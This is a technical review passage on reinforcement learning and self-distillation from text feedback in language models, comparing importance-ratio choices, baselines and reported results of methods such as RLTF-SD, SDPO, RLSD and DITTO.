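E[ A(y₁) ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) ], with y₁ sampled from π(· | x₁)

Each answer is now weighted only by its advantage, so no answer can dominate a batch because of a huge importance ratio. However, the update is no longer the gradient of J_single.

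### What the update pursues

Suppose that A is simply the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let q(y) be the probability of answer y with feedback, averaged over the critiques the model might receive, and treat q as fixed. The update then maximises

Σ_y q(y) R(y) log π(y | x₀)

Wrong answers drop out of the sum. The maximum is at

π\*(y | x₀) = q(y) R(y) / Σ_z q(z) R(z)

which is the feedback-conditioned policy with its wrong answers removed. Training therefore pulls the unassisted model toward the successes that feedback produces, in the proportions in which feedback produces them. This is reward-weighted imitation.

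In the three-answer example, the target gives A a probability of 0.44, B 0.56 and C zero. B relies on a fact from the critique and now gets full weight. This bias does no visible harm on the training question, because the target is always correct there. But the model learns to use a fact from the critique, so on new questions, where there is no critique, it has to make one up. Xia and colleagues warn that correct answers that depend strongly on a hint may teach a model to exploit the hint and are unlikely to transfer.

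The same bias also makes the method fast. With exact weights, the total push toward A is the same as in ordinary sampling. Without the ratio, the push toward A is eight times as large and the push toward B is 500 times as large. A developer who wants the larger push toward A has to accept some of the extra push toward B, unless something else keeps answers like B out of the batch.

Training only on the correct revised answers is called rejection sampling, and it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered data set. If the developer subtracts a baseline from the reward, training also makes wrong answers less likely. Song and colleagues compare this version to advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an older reinforcement learning method that fits a policy to recorded actions and gives better actions more weight. The original AWR weights each action by the exponential of its advantage, which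 is always positive, so it never trains the policy to avoid an action. With negative weights the objective has no maximum, because log π(C | x₀) falls without limit as the probability of C approaches zero. An exact ratio would prevent this, since the weight on C would shrink along with its probability.

### RLTF-SD

Song and colleagues' method is called RLTF-SD, for "reinforcement learning from text feedback" and "self distillation". One training step goes as follows.

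1. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes eight first answers to each of 32 prompts.
2. The judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, writes a critique of each first answer.
3. The model writes a revised answer with the first answer and the critique in its prompt.
4. A checker or a judge scores both answers against the original prompt.
5. The training program subtracts the mean reward of the group's first answers from the reward of each revised answer. The result is the revised answer's advantage.
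6. It raises or lowers the probability of each revised answer given x₀, in proportion to that advantage.
7. It adds the ordinary multi-turn gradient, which trains first answers given x₀ and revised answers given x₁.

The multi-turn gradient has a coefficient of only 0.1, and in the mathematics runs the coefficient starts at zero and rises to 0.1, so the model learns mostly by imitating the revised answers. The model trains through LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to frozen weights.

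Song and colleagues write the update as a ratio whose denominator is a frozen copy of π(y₁ | x₀). At the first update on each batch, this ratio equals 1 and its gradient is ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀), so leaving out the ratio is equivalent to using a feedback-free denominator.

### Which answers set the baseline

GRPO would normally compare revised answers with one another. If every revised answer in a group is correct, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With success rate p and N answers, the chance of one or the other is

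pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 0.95 and N = 8, this probability is 0.663, nearly all of it from groups that are entirely correct. About two thirds of the groups therefore give the unassisted model no training signal, even though the model with feedback solves the problem almost every time. The remaining groups give it little. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.125 and the wrong one has −0.875, so the update mostly discourages a single mistake.

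The problem is worse if the exchange ends after a correct first answer, as it normally does in these experiments. Four wrong first answers lead to only four revisions, and at p = 0.95 the chance that all four are correct is 81%.

The first-turn baseline avoids this. If one of the eight first answers was correct, the baseline is 0.125 and every correct revision has an advantage of 0.875. This advantage shrinks only as the model becomes reliable without feedback.

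Song and colleagues prove that the first-turn baseline leaves the average gradient unbiased, but the proof requires the exact importance ratio, which the final method leaves out. Without the ratio, the choice of baseline changes what the model learns. Let p₀ be the success rate of first answers and p₁ that of revised answers. Since R − p₀ = (R − p₁) + (p₁ − p₀), the average update is

E[ (R − p₁) ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) ] + (p₁ − p₀) E[ ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) ]

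The first term is the update with a second-turn baseline. The second term raises the probability of every revised answer, right or wrong, with a weight equal to the advantage that feedback still gives. The first-turn baseline therefore adds plain imitation of the feedback-conditioned policy, and this imitation weakens as the unassisted model's performance approaches its performance with feedback.

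The table shows the average push on each answer in the three-answer example: its probability with feedback, times its weight, times its advantage.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio, first-turn baseline (0.051) | 0.047 | 0.001 | −0.048 |
| No ratio, no baseline (rejection sampling) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| No ratio, first-turn baseline (0.051) | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.005 |
| No ratio, second-turn baseline (0.90) | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

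When the unassisted model rarely succeeds, RLTF-SD is almost the same as rejection sampling. But once the unassisted model succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a problem, RLTF-SD gives a correct revision an advantage of 0.2 and a wrong one −0.8, while rejection sampling still gives every correct revision a weight of 1. None of the baselines changes the balance between A and B, because both earn the same reward.

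Song and colleagues also considered subtracting the reward of the first answer that each revision replaced. They rejected this baseline because it is noisier than a group mean and ignores cases where both answers are correct. If revisions follow only wrong first answers, the baseline is always zero and the method becomes rejection sampling.

### Results without feedback

The table compares first answers after training. The GRPO column shows the better of the single-turn and multi-turn runs on each task. DeepMath, like DAPO, is a training set for mathematics. LitBench and WritingBench are creative writing tests that a language model scores from 1 to 10. The other scores are shares of correct answers.

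| Task | Better GRPO run | RLTF-SD | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest Path | 0.385 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 0.058 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
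| WritingBench | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

RLTF-SD beats both GRPO runs on every benchmark, but the margin varies widely. It solves about 86 more of the 200 test puzzles on Knights and Knaves, 10 or 11 more of the 500 problems on MATH500, and less than one more of the 30 problems on AIME24.

Revised answers show a similar split between tasks. After multi-turn GRPO, a critique raised accuracy on Shortest Path by 45 percentage points. After RLTF-SD, it added only 6 points (0.830 to 0.892), so the model had learned to solve without a critique most of the problems that used to need one. On MATH500, a critique still added 18 points after RLTF-SD (0.548 to 0.725), about as much as after multi-turn GRPO (17 points). A procedure for solving one grid also works on others, but a critique of an algebra mistake may not help much with other problems.

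The content of the critiques mattered, because RLTF-SD did clearly worse when Song and colleagues told the model only whether its first answer was correct. The judge is about 30 times as large as the model in training, so some of the gain may come from the judge passing its own ability to the smaller model through its critiques. A baseline trained on answers written by the judge would have measured this effect, but the paper doesn't include one.

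The last column shows Song and colleagues' second method, which adds a task to multi-turn GRPO. The model learns to predict the critique from the prompt and its own first answer. Because the critique is a training target rather than an addition to the prompt, the model does not have to imitate answers written with information it lacks. This method did better than RLTF-SD on all three puzzles and on MATH500, but worse on creative writing.

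### The ablation

Song and colleagues tested the parts of RLTF-SD on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500 after training on DAPO. They replaced the first-turn baseline with a second-turn baseline, the whole objective with rejection sampling, or put the feedback-conditioned probability back into the denominator with either PPO or CISPO clipping. They report the results as training curves.

RLTF-SD outperformed every variant. Both clipped ratios made training less stable. Without a ratio, the first-turn baseline worked much better than the second-turn baseline. Rejection sampling performed worse than either baseline, which suggests that the model also learns from wrong revisions, or at least benefits from a signal that fades as it improves.

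Song and colleagues conclude that variance does more damage than bias. The clipped runs only weakly support this. Their CISPO-style formula keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the clipped ratio acts as a fixed multiplier and ε is, say, 0.2, every weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the weights can add very little noise. If the gradient instead passes through the clipping function, a token outside the range has no gradient. In the invented Shortest Path numbers, "right" has a ratio of 0.056, so training would skip the one token that most needs to change. PPO clipping keeps that token in a correct answer but gives it a weight of 0.056, compared with 1 when there is no ratio. The ratio-free version may therefore perform better because its bias makes it teach unlikely tokens faster.

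### How noisy the weights were

In an appendix, Song and colleagues measure the gap between the two policies on AIME24. The log-ratio averaged 142.16 per answer and 0.129 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.551 across tokens. The positive signs suggest that they divided the probability with feedback by the probability without it. A typical revised answer would then have an importance weight of e⁻¹⁴², or about 10⁻⁶², which is too small to use in training.

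But the experiments weight each token separately, and the evidence is much weaker for tokens. If the log-ratios were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.551 would give a second moment of 1.35, so 100 weighted tokens would be equivalent to about 74 unweighted ones, which is a tolerable loss. Song and colleagues read the figures as a sign of a long tail. There may well be one, but a mean and a standard deviation are not enough to show it.

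The 142-nat gap is also evidence against calling the remaining bias "mild". It makes exact weights useless, and it separates the imitation target from what the unassisted model writes. Leaving out the ratio therefore changes the objective a great deal, though the change evidently helped on these tasks.

*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) also attributes unstable gradients to large importance weights in BREAD and LUFFY, two methods that train on expert solutions. This explanation is doubtful for LUFFY because its shaping function caps each token's gradient weight at 0.25.

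### Imitating only successful second attempts

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling as one part of a longer loop. The model attempts a task and receives feedback from the environment. If the attempt earns less than full reward, the model writes a reflection on what to change and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. Reinforcement learning trains the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which receives the second attempt's reward. A separate loss then trains the model to produce the second attempt from the original task alone, but only if that attempt earned a reward above zero.

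The loss as written has no importance ratio and no baseline. Shi and colleagues report also using clipping, a KL penalty and importance sampling to stabilise this phase, but they do not specify the denominator of the importance ratio.

Two of the tasks, FrozenLake and Sokoban, are grid games in which the model has to work out the rules and the meaning of the symbols from experience. The third, HotpotQA, requires searching Wikipedia to answer questions. The table compares the final reward with that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

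| Model and task | Ordinary RL | Full method | No reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The grid games suit imitation well. The reflection prompt asks for a rulebook covering what the symbols mean, what each action does and which strategies work. By default the symbols keep their meanings across grids, so a good rulebook helps on every grid, much like the fixed prompt in context distillation. A model can learn the rulebook once and then play without it. In HotpotQA, where the gains are smaller, each question needs different facts.

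In the "no reflection" runs, the model saw its whole first attempt and a general instruction to do better. It was still trained to imitate successful second attempts, yet with Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake, final performance was well below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The contents of the prompt for the second attempt mattered a great deal. Removing the memory that carries successful reflections over to later tasks had little effect in most cases, and slightly helped Olmo on Sokoban. No experiment tested the method without the imitation loss, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from imitation.

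Shi and colleagues restrict reflection to failed attempts because training became unstable when the model also reflected on its successes. Some reflections contained shortcuts that guaranteed success on one task but were useless on others. Early in training, second attempts also earned most of the reward and drowned out the signal from first attempts. The paper gives no figures for these problems, but they are consistent with the poor result of constant hints in Guide.

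### Drafts and revisions in one group

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) trains a model called DITTO to imitate people, such as a character in a novel, a student with a particular misconception or one party in a negotiation. The model writes eight drafts, a judge comments on each, and the model revises each draft with the comments in its prompt. All sixteen answers form one GRPO group.

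For a refined answer, both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio use the prompt without feedback. The ratio therefore starts at 1, and GRPO's usual clipping limits how far it moves. A second loss trains the model on the refined answers with the feedback in the prompt, so that the model also gets better at using feedback.

The baseline is the mean of all sixteen rewards, which is halfway between the first-turn and second-turn baselines. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this baseline adds half as much plain imitation as the first-turn baseline. If one draft in eight succeeds and every refined answer does, the mean is 0.5625 and each refined answer has an advantage of 0.4375, so the group still provides a training signal.

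Starting from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, DITTO averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 before training. It scored higher than GRPO on eight of the tasks, but each score comes from about 100 test items, so many of the single-task differences could be chance. The largest gains over GRPO were 0.14 on choosing the reply that fits a person's history and 0.11 on both false-belief questions and predicting the decisions of fictional characters. These tasks have fixed correct answers, so the gains cannot come from learning what a judge scores highly. On the judged tasks, the model may well have learned this, because GPT-5-nano wrote the comments used in training and also scored most of those tests.

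Sun and colleagues ran their ablation on Sotopia, where two agents pursue private goals in conversation. A variant that imitated only selected refined answers, modelled on Shi and colleagues' method, did worse than DITTO. Sun and colleagues suggest that noisy scores hurt this variant because it lacked normalised rewards. Methods that match the self-teacher's token probabilities collapsed on most measures. Without the second loss, performance rose early and then levelled off, while the gap between refined answers and drafts shrank. DITTO also kept its character's secrets better than GRPO did. The judge's comments covered secret-keeping, but it counted for little in the overall score. No run used the feedback-conditioned probability as the denominator of an importance ratio.

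### The conflict over the denominator

In Guide, a feedback-free denominator made training unstable, and Nath and colleagues put the hint in the denominator instead. In RLTF-SD, the feedback-free denominator worked best.

Part of the conflict comes from the groups comparing different versions of the ratio. Song and colleagues plot the feedback-free version against two clipped versions of the feedback-conditioned ratio. Guide also trained badly with a clipped feedback-conditioned ratio, but it worked with an unclipped one. Song and colleagues show no curve for an unclipped ratio, although they state that the feedback-free version also did better than full correction. Both sets of curves would fit a single ranking, with the unclipped feedback-conditioned ratio first, no ratio second and the clipped ratio last. Beacon, by Wang and colleagues, does not fit that ranking, because it trained successfully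 with a clipped ratio.

The experiments also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Guide | RLTF-SD | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Hints based on a reference solution | The first answer and a critique of it | A judge's comments on the draft |
| When the model sees it | After eight failures | After a wrong first answer | After every draft |
| Baseline | Mean of plain and hinted answers | Mean of first answers | Mean of drafts and refined answers |
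| Clipping in the final method | None | None on revised answers | GRPO's usual clipping |
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct |
| Tasks | Mathematics | Puzzles, mathematics, writing | Simulating people |

Of these, the baseline is a plausible cause. Guide gives hints after eight failures, so the first-turn baseline would be zero, and RLTF-SD would ignore wrong revisions and imitate correct ones. Guide's baseline is above zero as soon as one hinted answer succeeds. If half of them succeed, the baseline is 0.25, and every wrong hinted answer has a negative advantage. With a feedback-free denominator, every token in a wrong hinted answer starts at full weight, including tokens the model would almost never write without the hint. Lowering the probability of tokens that are already unlikely can produce large, erratic gradients. With the hint in the denominator,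 those tokens have small ratios and contribute little to the update.

DITTO complicates this account because it combines a mixed baseline with a feedback-free denominator, yet Sun and colleagues report steady improvement over about 100 steps. Its clipping may be the reason, because it limits how far an update can push down the tokens of a wrong answer. Nath and colleagues do not say whether their unstable run used clipping or Guide's reshaping factor, 1/(P + r), where r is a token's ratio and P is the 90th percentile of the ratios in that answer.

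The size of the updates may also matter. RLTF-SD and DITTO both train LoRA adapters, which restrict how far the weights can move. RLTF-SD makes one update per batch, whereas Guide's algorithm allows several, and a feedback-free ratio is exactly 1 only for the first update. The evidence also differs, since Nath and colleagues judged stability by the reward during training, while Song and colleagues judged it by accuracy on test problems.

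A decisive experiment would train one model on the same problems and hints, using each of the two denominators with and without clipping. Testing these four versions with both the first-turn baseline and the mixed baseline would take eight runs, each repeated with several random seeds. If the feedback-free runs became unstable only with the mixed baseline and no clipping, that combination would explain Guide's result. If they were stable throughout, the cause would have to be Guide's model, its data or its larger number of updates. The experiment should use new test questions without hints and measure how many answers rely on information that was never in the prompt, because reward alone is not enough to distinguish A from B.

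## Re-weighting the unassisted model's next-token probabilities

"Re-weighting" also refers to a second operation, in which the unassisted model writes the answers and a self-teacher with the feedback in its prompt re-scores them. This operation changes the training target for the next token at each position, whereas an importance weight changes how much a finished answer counts. The developer multiplies the unassisted model's probability for every possible token by a factor, rescales the results to sum to 1, and trains the unassisted model toward the new distribution.

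Importance re-weighting and re-weighting the student's next-token probabilities use inverse ratios. In the invented Shortest Path numbers, the importance ratio for "right" as the first token is 0.05/0.9. If the student wrote the answer, there is no sampling mismatch to correct, and the developer can multiply the student's 0.05 by 0.9/0.05, or 18, to get a target of 0.9. Doing this for every token reproduces the self-teacher's distribution exactly, so plain self-distillation is the special case that uses the full ratio.

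### SDPO

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). One training step goes as follows.

1. The student writes a group of answers to a question.
2. The environment checks them and returns feedback, such as a runtime error and the input that caused it.
3. The training program builds the self-teacher's prompt from the question and whatever help is available, which can be the error output or a correct answer from the same group.
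4. It places the student's original answer after this prompt and computes the self-teacher's next-token probabilities at every position.
5. It updates the weights to reduce the KL divergence from the student to the self-teacher, summed over positions, while treating the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed.

The update has the form of a policy gradient in which each possible next token v has its own advantage:

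A(v) = log( π(v | x₀, feedback, answer so far) / π(v | x₀, answer so far) )

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and trains only on tokens that the student wrote. Suppose the student gave "infeasible" a probability of 0.9 and the critique lowers this to 0.02. SDPO then gives "infeasible" an advantage of −3.8 and "right" an advantage of +2.9, even though "right" does not appear in the answer. SDPO can therefore learn from a group in which every answer is wrong.

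Hübotter and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's function includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher lowers the probability of only the few tokens that set the end of the range. This shows how precisely SDPO can locate an error, but the original request gives no reason to leave n out. A student that learned the correction would probably give the next user a worse answer, as in the example of the alphabetical order of tied customers.

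#### Results

The main experiment used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6 and an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by the self-teacher reached 42.7%. Training and validation appear to use the same problems, and the unit tests used in training are a random half of the validation tests. The gain therefore reflects learning these problems more than an ability to solve new ones.

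On science questions and tool use, with new test questions, the environment returned only whether an answer was right or wrong. SDPO used a correct answer from the group as feedback for the failed ones. Across two models and five tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The largest gain was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, from 56.7% to 80.0%, but SDPO scored about three points below GRPO in biology with both models. SDPO's answers were also, on average, less than a third as long as GRPO's.

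Part of the gain comes from the feedback and part from scoring each token separately. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's per-token advantages over each answer, the method still beat GRPO but did worse than the full version.

The quality of the self-teacher matters a great deal. SDPO beat GRPO by a wide margin with the larger Qwen3 models and by a slight one with the smaller models, but it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The self-teacher's prompt also mattered. The trained student reached 48.3% when that prompt contained the error output and a correct answer. Adding the student's failed attempt lowered this to 44.5% and raised the share of the self-teacher's new answers that produced the same output as the failed attempt from 10% to 30%.

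When the self-teacher changed along with the student without restraint, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy was 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at its initial weights and 49.3% with one that followed the student slowly.

#### A self-teacher that learns to read feedback

SDPO never directly trains the self-teacher to use feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) argues that the self-teacher's usefulness therefore levels off as the student improves. The paper's method alternates between two updates. The first trains the self-teacher on the student's answers, so that adding the feedback to the prompt raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. The second trains the student to match the improved self-teacher, as in SDPO.

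Li and colleagues go too far in describing SDPO's self-teacher as "fixed" and "passive", because Hübotter and colleagues found that its accuracy rose substantially through the shared weights. But the extra training did help. Li and colleagues report better results than SDPO and ordinary reinforcement learning on science questions and code, although they found that ordinary reinforcement learning still did best on difficult mathematics and when training began from a base model that had not learned to follow instructions.

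### Habits that come with the teacher

Plain matching trains the student on every difference between the two distributions, whatever its cause. The self-teacher may assign "Therefore" a higher probability than "So" because of its prompt template or slightly older weights, and the student learns this difference along with the correction. In the measurements by Hossain and colleagues described earlier, the reference solution accounted for less than a third of the divergence. The log-ratio is also unbounded, so a trivial difference over a token to which the self-teacher assigns very low probability can produce a large update.

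### Letting the reward set the direction

Yang and colleagues, who criticised plain matching with a mutual-information argument, keep the self-teacher in their method, RLSD, but let it affect only the size of each token's update. The reward alone determines whether the tokens of an answer become more or less likely.

Let p be the student's probability for a token it wrote and q the self-teacher's. The multiplier m is q/p if the answer has a positive advantage and p/q if the advantage is negative. Tokens that the hidden information supports get more credit in correct answers, and tokens that it contradicts get more blame in wrong ones. RLSD clips the multiplier and blends it with 1:

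token advantage = A × ( (1 − λ) + λ clip(m, 0.8, 1.2) )

Suppose a wrong answer contains a number misread from a diagram. The student assigns that number a probability of 0.6, and the self-teacher assigns it 0.1. The multiplier is 0.6/0.1 = 6, which clipping reduces to 1.2. With λ = 0.5, the token gets 1.1 times the normal penalty.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct for 200 steps and tested it on five benchmarks of reasoning about images.

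| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.49 |
| Self-distillation on full solutions | 52.49 |
| SDPO | 52.74 |
| GRPO plus a self-distillation loss | 52.91 |
| GRPO | 53.86 |
| RLSD | 56.18 |

RLSD needed only the final answer as its privileged information, while plain self-distillation used full solutions from a much larger model. RLSD also outperformed GRPO trained for twice as many steps.

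The 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small intervention. In the stated settings, λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps. The self-teacher can therefore change a token's update by at most 10%, and after step 50 the method is ordinary GRPO. Another formula in the paper omits λ. If that formula was the one used, the self-teacher's influence would last throughout training. The results table has no error margins, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain a second run would reproduce.

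Yang and colleagues also prove that the self-teacher can never turn credit for a token into blame. They claim this means hidden information cannot affect the direction of training, but that doesn't follow. An update is the sum of many token gradients, and changing their relative sizes changes the direction of the sum. The tight limits make leakage much less likely but don't rule it out.

RLSD also loses one of the main attractions of feedback, the ability to learn from a problem when all eight answers are wrong, because A is then zero and the multiplier has no effect. The student cannot learn to start with "right" until it has written "right" in a successful answer.

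### Comparing the teacher before and after feedback

*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the teacher's habits in another way. A language model acting as judge reads the student's answer and writes feedback. The method then computes the teacher's next-token probabilities twice, once with the question and the student's answer in the prompt and once with the feedback added. A preference for "Therefore" that is unrelated to the feedback appears in both sets of probabilities, so comparing them removes it.

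Let b(v) be the teacher's probability for token v before the feedback and f(v) its probability after. The score S(v) is the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

S(v) = ( f(v) − b(v) ) / ( 1 − b(v) ) if the probability rises

S(v) = ( f(v) − b(v) ) / b(v) if it falls

The score is 1 if feedback makes the token certain, −1 if it rules the token out and 0 if it changes nothing. The training target t applies these scores to the student's own probabilities p:

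t(v) = p(v) exp( βS(v) ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(v) exp( βS(v) )

The constant β sets the strength of the re-weighting. This target is the best compromise between a high average score and staying close to the student. For any candidate distribution π, the definition of t gives βS = log(t/p) + log Z, and therefore

E_π[S] − (1/β) D( π ‖ p ) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) D( π ‖ t )

Z does not depend on π, so the left side is largest when the last divergence is zero, which means π = t.

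#### No change, no update

If the feedback leaves all the teacher's probabilities at a position unchanged, every score is 0 and every factor exp(βS) is 1. Z is then the sum of the student's probabilities, which is also 1, so the target equals the student's current distribution. The divergence between them is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Plain matching would still move the student toward the teacher if their probabilities differed for reasons unrelated to the feedback.

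#### The bound

Since S lies between −1 and 1, each factor exp(βS) lies between e^(−β) and e^β. Z is an average of these factors, weighted by the student's probabilities, so it lies in the same range. The ratio t(v)/p(v) is one of these factors divided by Z, so it lies between e^(−2β) and e^(2β).

With β = 1, no probability can change by more than a factor of 7.4. But the main experiments used β = 10, which allows a factor of 485 million, so the bound hardly restricts anything in practice.

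In the Shortest Path example, suppose the teacher and the student both start at 0.05 for "right", 0.9 for "infeasible" and 0.05 for a third token, and the critique changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08. The scores are 0.89, −0.98 and 0.03. The target for "right" is 0.24 with β = 1 and 0.9998 with β = 10, which is higher than the teacher's 0.9.

A small β only delays this result. The method builds each target from the student's current probabilities, so the same scores multiply them again in the next round. If the student reached its target every time, β = 1 would take "right" to 0.96 after four rounds. The process ends when the judge finds nothing to correct, because Moeini and colleagues then leave the judge's comment out of the teacher's prompt, which makes every score zero. If the judge keeps criticising good answers, nothing else in the target stops the process.

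### Two ways to score the same feedback

Earlier methods scored each token by its log-ratio, log( f(v)/b(v) ). Moeini and colleagues show that this score can favour a wrong token even when the feedback supports the right one. In their example, feedback raises the teacher's probability of the correct token from 95% to 98% and of a wrong token from 1% to 1.2%. The last two columns show the target for a student that initially assigns each token a probability of one third, with β = 1.

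| Token | Before | After | Log-ratio | Score S | Target from log-ratio | Target from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.031 | 0.600 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Wrong | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.182 | 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.008 | −1.609 | −0.800 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The log-ratio measures proportional growth. A token that starts at 95% probability can grow by at most 5.3%, so its log-ratio cannot exceed 0.051, however strongly the feedback supports it. The wrong token's probability grew by 20%, so it scores higher, although it gained only 0.2 percentage points. S divides each token's gain by the most it could have gained. The correct token gained 3 of a possible 5 points and scores 0.6, and the wrong token gained 0.2 of a possible 99 and scores 0.002.

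This choice of score comes from inductive logic. If evidence supports one hypothesis more strongly than another, it should support the opposite of the first less strongly than the opposite of the second. The feedback cut the chance of any token other than the correct one from 5% to 2%, but the chance of any token other than the wrong one only from 99% to 98.8%. The correct token should therefore score higher, but the log-ratio ranks the wrong token first, which violates the rule. Crupi and Tentori proved in 2013 that, given three other conditions, only S and scores that rank tokens in the same order satisfy the rule. The theorem determines only the ranking, not the numerical scale of S or the value of β.

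In a small synthetic task, Moeini and colleagues mixed such examples with ordinary ones in which feedback raised the correct token's probability from 40% to 60%. A student trained by exact optimisation with log-ratios came to prefer the wrong token once the 95% cases made up more than about 60% of the data, while one trained with S always preferred the correct token.

The failure occurs only when the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. If the student also started at 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, multiplying by the full ratios would give exactly 0.98, 0.012 and 0.008, and the correct token would remain the most likely. In self-distillation, the student's and teacher's probabilities start close together, so the synthetic task shows a real flaw in the log-ratio but not how often it matters.

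### Advice about a path the student never takes

Re-scoring the student's own text can leave most of the feedback unused. The critique in the Shortest Path exchange described the whole route, but the student's answer ended at "infeasible". The self-teacher can correct the first token, but the answer has no later tokens where the advice to go down three times would apply. If the student had started with a wrong move, the later advice would have been about cells that its route never reached.

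Moeini and colleagues therefore add answers that the teacher writes with the feedback in its prompt. These answers follow the advice to the end, so the student can practise the later steps before it reliably takes the first one. The loss has two parts:

- D( p ‖ t ) at beginnings that the student would write.
- D( t ‖ p ) at beginnings that the target policy would write.

A simple method would use the student's answers for one part and the teacher's for the other. Moeini and colleagues instead pool all the answers and use each of them in both parts, with importance weights. If a share λ of the pool comes from the student and the rest from the target policy, a beginning u has the probability m(u) = λp(u) + (1 − λ)t(u) in the pool. Its weights in the two parts are

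p(u)/m(u) ≤ 1/λ and t(u)/m(u) ≤ 1/(1 − λ)

With λ = 1/2, neither weight can exceed 2. The weights use the mixture denominator described earlier, but here the second part of the loss gives answers written with feedback a weight near 2, so they do contribute to training.

Pooling helps most near the start of an answer, where both policies often write the same tokens. With λ = 1/2, the effective sample size for each part is 1/(2 − κ) of the pool, where κ measures the overlap between the two policies' distributions of answer beginnings. If the distributions are identical, κ is 1 and every answer counts fully in both parts. Far into a long answer, κ may be close to 0, which makes the fraction close to one half, as if each part had used only its own answers.

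The experiments also depart from the theory, because the extra answers come from the teacher with feedback, not from the target policy t. The weight for the second part can then exceed 2, and Moeini and colleagues clip it at 2. Clipping affected about 1% of the weights in three training runs. That figure doesn't include weights close to zero, which would also waste the teacher's answers.

### Gains on the task and losses elsewhere

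Moeini and colleagues trained student models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each student's teacher was a frozen copy of that student, and the judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash, a much stronger model. W2S-OPD is an earlier method that uses log-ratios. All scores are percentages, measured without feedback.

| Task | Before training | SDPO | W2S-OPD | Moeini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia Fantasy | 2.8 | 61.0 | 41.7 | 98.3 |
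| EmbodiedEval | 57.3 | 73.7 | 60.8 | 82.1 |
| Chemistry | 31.9 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 50.2 |
| Physics | 53.8 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 66.9 |
| Biology | 22.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| Materials science | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| ToolAlpaca (tool use) | 47.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 61.9 |

Trivia Fantasy consists of 20 invented facts about where objects are, and only the judge has the answers. The test repeats the training questions, so it measures memory. It also shows how advice can be wasted. Once a student has chosen a wrong option, the teacher tends to continue with that choice, and only a few earlier tokens contain the correction.

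The other tasks use new test questions. EmbodiedEval tests whether the planner of a simulated robot follows behavioural guidelines. The gains are large on EmbodiedEval and in chemistry and physics, but the confidence intervals overlap in biology, materials science and tool use.

The baselines may be weaker here than they could be. In the original SDPO experiments, chemistry scores rose by about 40 points, compared with 4 here, although the models and feedback differed. All the methods here used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ on the science questions, whereas Yang and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ as SDPO's original setting. The error margins come from three checkpoints of one training run rather than from repeated runs.

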